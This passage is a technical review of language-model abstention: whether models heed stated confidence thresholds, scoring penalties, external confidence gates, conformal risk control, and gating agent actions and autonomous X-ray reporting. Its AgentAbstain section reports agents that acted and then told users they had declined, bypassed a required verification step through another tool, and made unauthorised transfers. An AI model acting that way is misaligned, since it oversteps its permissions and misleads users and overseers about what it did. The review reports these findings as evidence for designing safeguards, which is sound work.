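### Evidence that models do use their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict RiskEval, since it found that confidence strongly predicts when a model abstains and that changing confidence changes abstention. The researchers took Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted its activations on questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model more confident, and subtracting it made the model less so. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they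 subtracted the most and 7.0% when they added the most. About two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the abstention option and the answers, and another quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

Another part of the study used prompts that gave a confidence threshold, from 0 to 100%, below which the models were to abstain. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it followed the threshold only loosely. When its calibrated confidence in an answer was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

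The two sets of findings are compatible because the causal study examines which questions a model abstains on, while RiskEval tests whether it abstains more when the penalty for errors is higher. Suppose a model abstains when its confidence is below 0.3 and answers otherwise, whatever the penalty. Its confidence then predicts its abstentions perfectly. But when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the model still answers questions on which its confidence is between 0.3 and 0.9, although it should abstain on them.

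Other design differences probably made abstention more likely in the causal study. It used multiple-choice questions with abstention as a numbered fifth option. When the models could decide freely whether to abstain, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry". Even then, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The stated thresholds had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and chose one that worked. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend on the prompt's wording, just as its answers can.

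Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The tests used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a prompt that stated the threshold directly. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points.

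Moon also gave each model one of its own answers with a stated probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models' choices still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison. But when they had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

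Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds, which helped only partly. At a threshold of 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94% of them. So irrelevant wording can undo a model's learned abstention. Wording can't change an external rule in this way, although it may change the score the rule uses.

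### Stating penalties in tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames much of this readiness to answer on the way developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In the cost rule, l and a are then both zero, so the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who optimise their models for such tests therefore encourage guessing.

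Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. If a test kept the penalty hidden, models that abstain often would do better under some penalties and models that rarely abstain would do better under others. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in use, but this harm varies too much between applications for a general test to reflect it.

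A later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, unlike the models in RiskEval. This may be because the four were mostly stronger models and the prompt spelled out the rule for abstaining. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were answering too often.

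The experiment also tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without | Ordinary accuracy, with | Stated penalty of 1, without | Stated penalty of 1, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
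| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who used the stated penalty would adopt it. This supports using the proposal to change developers' incentives. It is weaker evidence about how models behave in use, because users rarely state a threshold, according to the paper.

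### Applying the rule outside the model

Because models follow stated costs only loosely, an operator should set the abstention threshold in separate software. Recent results suggest that this helps but doesn't guarantee an abstention rule worth using.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a confidence gate on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each model listed the facts it needed to answer a question and rated its confidence in each one. The gate let the model answer only if the average rating was at least 0.90. On average, the models answered 87.6% of the questions with the gate, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions.

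Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does compared with the good a correct answer does. Correct answers also fell, from 86.9% to 78.7% of questions, so the gate removed about two correct answers for every error. If abstaining does neither harm nor good, the gate is worth using only if an error does at least about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. If an error does nine times as much harm, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.90, the average score per 100 questions rises from −31 to about −1.4. Always abstaining would score 0, which is slightly better, because only 89.7% of the accepted answers were right and the break-even point is 90%. A rating of 0.90 didn't mean a 90% chance of being right, and Şenol doesn't treat it as one.

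A selector trained on graded answers can do better than a model's own confidence at deciding when to abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one on 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions and compared it with a gate that applied thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 to the model's calibrated P(True) score. On new trivia questions, the selector had higher coverage than the gate (30.9% against 20.2%) and lower selective risk (14.5% against 23.0%). Training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding correct answers and penalising errors, brought no consistent gain. On a second set of factual questions, even the selector scored lower than always abstaining.

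Moon found the same problem with recalibrated P(True) scores. When the calibration questions came from TriviaQA and the new questions from PopQA, a gate at 0.75 scored worse than always abstaining. A separate test on OLMo 3 7B also calibrated on TriviaQA, but its new questions were an even mix of TriviaQA and PopQA. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the gate lost 0.89 points per question with raw scores and 0.04 after recalibration on 100 marked answers. It gained 0.02 with 200 marked answers and 0.04 with 2,540.

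## Validating the gate before use

After choosing a confidence signal and a threshold, an operator needs evidence that the gate will meet its error target on new cases. The best evidence comes from testing the gate on cases with known answers that were not used to build it.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

A gate tends to look better on the data used to tune or select it than on new data. Suppose an operator tries ten gates, each with a true error rate of 2%, and tests each on its own 100 accepted answers. There is a 76% chance that at least one gate makes no errors, and an operator who picked that gate would wrongly think it nearly perfect.

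In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested a gate that withholds answers to questions with false premises. Wagner split the questions into four parts, using the first to train a probe, the second to set the threshold, the third to compute an upper bound on the error rate with the threshold frozen, and the fourth to check the result. Wagner warns that the target error rate must also be fixed in advance, because the bound is no longer valid if someone tries several targets and reports one that the gate met. An operator who tests perturbed versions of questions should keep all versions of a question in the same part, or the test will include near copies of questions used to set the threshold.

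A single division of the data can give a good result by chance, so Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions for each of five small models. The bound met its target in only 45 to 55 of the divisions, depending on the model. The final check exceeded the target in at most 3.8% of those divisions.

### Risk-coverage curves

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the operator lowers the threshold step by step and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The curve shows where a stricter threshold helps. When Şenol raised a gate's threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, coverage fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 cut coverage by 6.1 percentage points and the error rate by 0.9 points.

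The operator should draw one curve for the original questions and one for each type of perturbation, and compare them at the same threshold. Comparing them only at the same coverage would hide a problem, because the gate can't switch thresholds when a user happens to word a question badly. Here is a hypothetical comparison:

| Threshold | Coverage, original | Selective risk, original | Coverage, perturbed | Selective risk, perturbed |
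|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 4.0% | 78% | 9.0% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 1.0% | 59% | 5.0% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.5% | 25% | 0.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the perturbation hardly changes coverage but makes errors five times as common, so some answers become wrong while their scores stay high. At 0.95, many answers' scores fall below the threshold, and selective risk barely rises. The stricter gate is much safer under this perturbation, but it withholds answers to three-quarters of the perturbed questions.

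### How many cases a bound requires

The Clopper-Pearson bound, the usual upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, is the highest true error rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed. With no errors among n accepted answers, the bound is about 3/n, as with flip rates. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accepted answers without an error. If the gate accepts 60% of cases, the operator needs about 5,000 labelled cases, and more if any errors turn up.

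| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed | Labelled cases needed at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 10,500 |

The operator has to choose the sample size before the test begins. Adding cases after each failure until the gate passes would give a bad gate several chances to pass. A good gate can also fail. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of 3,000 accepted answers without an error is 22%.

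Bounds for subgroups are much weaker. If 5% of the 3,000 accepted answers (150) concern children, the bound for children is 2% even with no errors. An operator who wants 95% confidence in ten subgroup bounds at once needs about 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 5,300 accepted answers per group with no errors. The same applies to types of perturbation. Few operators will be able to label so many cases, but they can still report the weaker bounds to show where evidence is limited.

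Rewording the same questions is not a way around this. If an operator writes ten versions of each of 300 questions and the gate accepts 3,000 correct answers, the bound is about 1%, not 0.1%, because a model may make the same error in every version. In a test on capitals and official languages, Wagner counted groups of matched questions instead of single questions. One of the 51 answered groups contained an error, which gives an upper bound of 9.0%. (Wagner doesn't rely on this figure, having chosen the two topics after seeing the results.)

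An operator can include perturbations in the count in two sound ways. The first is to test each question in one randomly chosen version, with each type of perturbation appearing as often as it does in use. This bounds the error rate that users will see. The second is to test every version and count the question as an error if the gate accepts a wrong answer to any of them. This bounds the share of questions with at least one accepted error among the versions tested.

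### Conformal risk control

The bound above applies to a threshold that the operator has already fixed. Two other methods choose the threshold from labelled cases, called calibration data, and still provide a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe one that works as follows for a gate:

1. The operator chooses a loss that can't rise when the threshold does. For example, the loss is 1 if the gate accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.
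2. They choose a target α for the average loss.
3. For each threshold, they add up the losses on the n calibration cases, add 1 as if the gate will accept a wrong answer on the next case, and divide by n + 1.
4. They use the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than α.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 2%, the total in step 3 can be at most 20, so the gate may accept up to 19 wrong answers. The average loss on a new case is then at most 2%. The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the new case is no more likely to be difficult than any of the others. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

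This 2% is a share of all cases, including those the gate withholds. If the gate accepts only 300 of the 999 cases and 19 of those answers are wrong, the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers, is 6.3%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that selective risk is more useful because anyone can see whether the system answered. But selective risk can rise when the threshold does, which breaks the condition in step 1. The 2022 paper proves that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

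*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk by adding a correction. The size of the correction depends on how far the threshold would move if one case were removed from the data. The threshold tends to move little when the signal ranks answers well. In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy among accepted answers from slightly below 90% to slightly above.

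### Learn then test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator chooses a maximum selective risk α and a maximum probability δ of approving a threshold whose risk exceeds α. The p-value for a threshold is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if its true selective risk were α. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, tests progressively looser ones until a p-value exceeds δ, and then uses the last threshold that passed.

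Take a target of 5% and a δ of 0.05:

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors | Observed selective risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 10 | 3.3% | 0.112 |

The operator uses 0.95. The observed risk at 0.90 is also below 5%, but a gate with a true risk of 5% would do at least that well 11% of the time. The operator must fix the order of the tests before seeing the data. A simpler alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds the limit is 0.017, so only 0.99 would pass.

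Learn then test requires independent calibration cases from the same population as the new ones. It gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control because it limits the chance of a bad threshold, but it also tends to reduce coverage. In the 2026 test on photographs, it set a stricter threshold than either version of conformal risk control.

### What an average leaves open

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal risk control limits the error rate averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator with unlucky calibration data could therefore get a gate that misses its target for as long as it is in use. The learn-then-test method makes this unlikely, but the error rate it controls is still an average over cases.

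Such an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients are children, and a gate accepts the same share of answers about children and adults. Of the accepted answers, 8% are wrong for children and 0.5% for adults. The overall selective risk is 0.9%, so the gate could pass a test with a target of 1%. Separate guarantees for children and adults would reveal the problem, but they would require more labelled cases.

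Both methods give guarantees only on average, not for any single answer. A gate that meets its target can accept both answers that are correct by a wide margin and answers that a one-word change would make wrong.

### Results for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, used the Clopper-Pearson bound to set thresholds on semantic entropy, as *COIN* (2025) had done. 100 times, they randomly split each set of questions in half, set the threshold on one half, and tested it on the other. The table shows TriviaQA results for five of their seven models at a target error rate of 5%.

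| Model | Error rate without a gate | Splits with a usable threshold | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100 | 4.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 100 | 4.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 96 | 3.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 66 | 3.8% | 23.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 1 | 5.7% | 29.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B without a gate but had higher coverage with one, probably because semantic entropy ranked its answers better. The result for Vicuna-7B shows a weakness in the guarantee that the procedure will rarely approve a bad threshold. Attempts that find no usable threshold count as successes, so if the procedure approves only one threshold in 100 attempts, that one can be bad without violating the guarantee. An operator who gets an approval should therefore repeat the procedure on other splits, as Wagner did, and distrust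 the approval if it rarely recurs.

Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so their guarantee applies to that similarity test, not to whether the answer is true. Their printed algorithm also keeps testing looser thresholds after one has failed, without tightening the limit, which their proof doesn't cover.

A guarantee doesn't make the error rate low, either. Xu, Chen and colleagues built a new confidence signal from the models' internal activations. It beat the rival signals on six sets of questions, but the accepted answers were correct only 75.0% of the time on average.

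None of these tests perturbed the questions. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2025) perturbed medical exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?*, but they did it by removing essential information, so the right response to a perturbed question was often to abstain rather than keep the same answer. They asked each question with and without that information, and with and without an option to abstain.

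They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. A larger set means more uncertainty. In the simplest version, the set contains every option whose probability is above a cutoff. Calibration data determine the cutoff at which the sets contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

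Models with larger sets were less accurate and generally abstained more, and removing information strengthened both relationships. This is encouraging, because a gate should withhold answers when essential facts are missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, however, weakened the link with abstention. Machcha and colleagues report correlations and not selective risk, so their results can't show how many wrong answers a gate would let through. They recommend adding risk-coverage summaries.

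### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees can fail when new cases differ from the calibration cases. If the hospital's gate is used at a second hospital where 40% of patients are children, its selective risk rises from 0.9% to 3.5%, even though the model and its accuracy for each group are the same. The operator could have predicted this increase only by reporting results for children and adults separately.

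A model update can break a guarantee even when the patients stay the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the theory treats the model as fixed. After an update, a score of 0.95 may correspond to a different error rate. A new prompt template or a different number format on the server can also change the scores or answers, so the operator should treat these changes as updates too.

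Adversarial inputs are worse because an attacker can look for questions whose wrong answers the gate will accept. A gate might make no errors on 3,000 ordinary questions and still fail on most of the attacker's. If 2% of incoming cases come from an attacker and the gate accepts a wrong answer to every one, accepted errors rise from 1% to about 3% of all cases.

### Restoring part of the guarantee

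If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the operator can reweight the calibration data. The 2022 paper on conformal risk control gives each calibration case a weight w, which is how common that kind of case is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. A threshold is acceptable for a new case x if

(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w(x)) / (Σ wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α

where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration case i, with a maximum of 1. This works only if the relation between questions and correct answers stays the same. The weights can come from unlabelled data, though the proof assumes that they are exact.

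In the hospital example, each child gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each adult 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Suppose the operator has 5,000 calibration cases and wants accepted errors on no more than 0.1% of cases. For a new child, the formula gives at least 8/5,008 = 0.16%, even if the gate made no errors on the calibration data. This is above the limit, so the gate must withhold every answer about a child. The operator would need about 8,000 calibration cases before the gate could accept any of these answers, compared with about 1,000 if the population hadn't changed.

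For adversarial inputs, the same paper replaces the loss on each calibration case with the worst loss over a stated set of perturbations. A case then counts against the gate if any version of it gets a wrong answer that clears the threshold. Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing for a margin for error, because an answer that is right only on the original wording no longer counts as a success.

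Counting errors on perturbed versions again lowers coverage. Suppose a gate with a threshold of 0.90 accepts 700 of 999 original questions and makes 15 errors, within the limit of 19 for a 2% target. If 60 questions have at least one version with an accepted error, the operator must raise the threshold. If the count falls to 19 only at 0.97, where the gate accepts 400 questions, coverage drops from 70% to 40%. The guarantee holds only for the perturbations in the set, so an attacker may find a wording that the operator didn't test.

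### Signs that a gate needs recalibration

Coverage, the share of cases the gate accepts, is the easiest thing to monitor because measuring it requires no labels. If a gate normally accepts 60% of 1,000 cases a day, chance alone will rarely move coverage below 55% or above 65%. A larger change suggests that the questions or the scores have changed. The operator should also track coverage for each subgroup, since a fall in one can cancel out a rise in another.

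Coverage can stay steady while errors rise, as it did at the 0.90 threshold in the earlier comparison. The operator therefore needs people to check a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose they check 300 a month and investigate if two or more are wrong. They would investigate in about 4% of months if the true error rate is still 0.1%, and in about 80% if it has risen to 1%. Complaints and corrections from users can give an earlier warning, but they miss errors that nobody notices.

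A third check is to run a fixed set of questions and their perturbed versions every week. Because the questions stay the same, a higher flip rate among answers above the threshold, or scores that differ from last week's, points to a change in the model or its software, possibly an update the provider didn't announce. A fixed set can't detect changes in what users ask, so the operator should also add recent questions to a separate set.

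Some methods adjust the threshold continuously. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that learns when to abstain, using partial feedback that may come from an adversary. After a change, such a method needs some feedback before it can adapt, so stopping the gate is better when one early error could be serious.

An operator should recalibrate after any known change to the model, the prompt or the population, without waiting for errors to appear. The operator should also recalibrate after an unexplained change in coverage, too many errors in the monthly sample, or a higher flip rate in the weekly test. Until the gate has passed again on fresh cases from the new conditions, the operator should send the gate's cases to a person, or go back to the last version that passed if the conditions in which it was tested still hold.

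## Gating autonomous actions in software, medicine and driving

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment service. A wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong action can do immediate harm and may be impossible to undo. Errors can also build up from step to step, and a reason to stop may appear only partway through the task.

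### Errors over many steps

If each step of a task has an independent 99% chance of being right and a single error ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates of 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent would have to be right on about 99.99% of its steps.

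The steps of a real task are rarely independent, so even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine the probability that the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the system correctly gives each a confidence of 0.5. If both steps depend on the same hidden fact, they succeed or fail together, and the task succeeds half the time. If the second step works only when the first fails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidence scores gives 0.25 in both cases.

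Lin and colleagues measured this effect on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives a predicted 49% of runs getting that far without an error, but the actual figure was 62%. It was higher because errors were concentrated in some runs, leaving more runs with none.

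If an agent is overconfident at each step, multiplying its confidence scores can overestimate how often it completes the whole task. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, overconfidence in the single answers made the product of its scores 0.47 too high in one condition. Operators should therefore measure how often an agent succeeds by counting completed tasks instead of multiplying scores.

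### Where to put the gate

Lin and colleagues argue that the chance of failure alone can't determine when someone should intervene, because some errors are harder to undo than others. Their example is that opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be. A gate is most useful just before an irreversible step, with a threshold set by how much harm an error there would do. In the following hypothetical examples, a correct action is worth 1, and the thresholds come from the cost rule derived earlier.

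| Action | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking a person | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| Save a draft email | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Send the email to a client | 49 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Delete the only copy of a record | 999 | 1 | 0.998 |

Asking a person before opening a file wastes more time than opening the wrong one, so that step needs no gate. Gating every step would also cause many needless interruptions. If each gate wrongly stops 1% of correct steps, 20 gates interrupt 18% of tasks in which every step is correct, compared with 1% for a single gate.

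The decision to allow an action should depend on confidence in the whole sequence of steps behind it, including the action itself. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to prepare a payment, such as reading the invoice and finding the supplier's account, and then pays at step 11. If each of the ten steps is right 99% of the time and any error would make the payment wrong, the payment will be right only about 90% of the time, even if the agent carries out the last step perfectly. An agent that reports 0.99 confidence in step 11 may be correct about that step, but using that figure would let the payment pass a 0.96 threshold that it should fail. Comparing the payment with the original invoice is a better check than asking the agent how sure it is of its latest step.

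The gate is also a practical place to test output stability. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a whole run several times is often impossible, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. Sampling five proposals at each of 20 steps would take 100 calls to the model. With five extra calls, software could instead pause the agent just before a payment, reword the instruction in five ways, and record which payment the agent would make each time without making any of them.

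Two proposed actions count as the same if they have the same consequences. A payment with a different reference text is usually the same action, but a payment with one different digit in the account number isn't. The test can miss errors made in earlier steps. If the agent misread the invoice at step 2, the misreading is already in its record of the task, and all five versions may repeat it. Rerunning the earlier steps that only read information would catch some of these errors.

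The order of steps also matters. An agent that has to cancel one flight and book another should check that the new flight has a seat before it cancels the old one. Otherwise, it could find out that the new flight is full only after the cancellation, which was the only step that needed a gate.

### Whether agents stop in time

Flight bookings of this kind are among the tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*, where Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models abstain at the right times. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. The tasks in each pair differ by one small change, which turns a request the agent should carry out into one it should refuse or ask about. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

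A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. The table gives results for three of the models, in percent.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
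| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The two best models scored almost the same but made different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on many tasks where it should have stopped, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed to do tasks it should have done. The second kind of failure is safer if the action is a bank transfer, though an operator would still have to pay someone to finish the work.

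The changes in these pairs alter what the agent ought to do, so the benchmark tests sensitivity to relevant differences rather than output stability. An agent could get every pair right and still pay a different account when a user rewords the request. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so the results don't show how often an agent would decide differently on a second run. Adding a few harmless rewordings to both versions of each task would test both parts of a margin for error, sensitivity and stability.

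Some kinds of problem were much easier to notice than others. The models got 67% of pairs right on average when the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

The models also weren't better at abstaining when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will abstain more reliably before deleting data than before summarizing it.

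In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained, it took the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had declined. Of these runs, 98 were on tasks that change something, where they made up about 4% of runs. For GPT-5.1 the rate was 10.1%. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold that much.

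A monitor that read only the agent's final message would count those 115 runs as successful abstentions. The gate has to examine each tool call before it runs, and it has to cover every way of performing the same action. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after noting in their output that the verification tool was missing. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, a check inside the payment service would reliably prevent this.

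Liu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then asks a question, runs a limited check or hands over to a person. These conditions are useful because they don't depend on a confidence signal, so the checkpoint would still block an agent that is confidently wrong about its authority.

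Across generations, the Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. All 17 models predate the current generation, so the exact scores are probably out of date. But because the trends are mixed, an operator has little reason to assume, without testing, that an upgrade will make an agent better at abstaining.

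### Confidence during a task

AgentAbstain measures agents' decisions but not their confidence. Lin and colleagues recorded confidence by asking agents at every step how sure they were of the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required looking up several facts. Its confidence was 17 percentage points below its success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. The calibration error over all steps was only 0.125, partly because these errors cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248). It was overconfident by about 25 points early in a task and 61 points late, although the late figure rests on only 13 observations.

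The household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps, show the pattern over a longer period. A plus sign in the table means the model was overconfident.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Error in stated chance of success, first ten steps | −12 points | +30 points |
| Error in stated chance of success, last ten steps | +42 points | +83 points |
| Error in confidence in single actions, last ten steps | −31 points | −13 points |
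| AUROC of stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of a prediction from the step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Late in a task, both models were far too confident that they would succeed and underconfident in their individual actions. Lowering both scores with the same correction would therefore improve the first but make the second worse. The number of steps taken so far predicted success much better than the model's own forecast, because failing runs tended to use up all 50 steps while successful ones finished early. For Llama-3.1-8B, an AUROC of 0.29 means that higher stated confidence tended to go with failure, so a gate that accepted the most confident forecasts would have done worse than choosing at random.

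Recalibration brought the average calibration error of Llama's forecasts almost to zero, but only by making them nearly constant, with an AUROC of 0.50.

In the runs that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and the models' average confidence in that action was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. In about six in ten of these runs, the agent later got back to needing as few steps as it had before the error. Yet only 10% and 8% of the runs succeeded because the agents had used so many of their steps on the repair, so even a reversible error may lead to failure when time is short.

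Lin and colleagues tested small models and didn't reword the tasks, so no one has yet measured how often actions that clear a given confidence threshold flip when the task is reworded. Until someone does, a step's position and the agent's stated confidence are both proxies for the flip rate an operator wants to know.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) mainly report a difference between types of tool. They took questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got wrong both with and without tools, and compared its confidence in the wrong answers. Lin and colleagues compare their own result to a different mismatch, which they attribute to this paper, between an agent's confidence that it should call a tool and its confidence in the final answer. Those two decisions do need separate thresholds, because a needless search wastes a few seconds while a wrong final answer may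 do harm.

| Tool and question set | Average confidence without the tool | Average confidence after training to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy but inflate the model's certainty, whereas code gives definite feedback. That is plausible, but the search tasks were factual questions and the code tasks were mathematics, so the tool may not be the only cause. Even with code, average confidence in wrong answers was at least 0.87, high enough to pass many gates. Training that rewarded accurate confidence reduced the calibration error of search agents by up to 68%, but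 their AUROC, which matters more for a gate, again improved less, by at most 17%.

An agent acts on what its tools return. Zhang and colleagues note that most methods use uncertainty to decide whether an agent should call a tool, and don't deal with errors in the tool's output. This gives operators a reason to include stale, incomplete and conflicting tool results among the perturbations they use to decide whether the agent may act.

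### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Medical imaging is a simpler case because the system takes one action per image. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist when it is highly confident that the image is normal. All other images go to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial program of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists supplied the correct labels. The program classified 130 images as normal with high confidence, but 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. In the terms used here, coverage was 8.5% and selective risk 7.7%.

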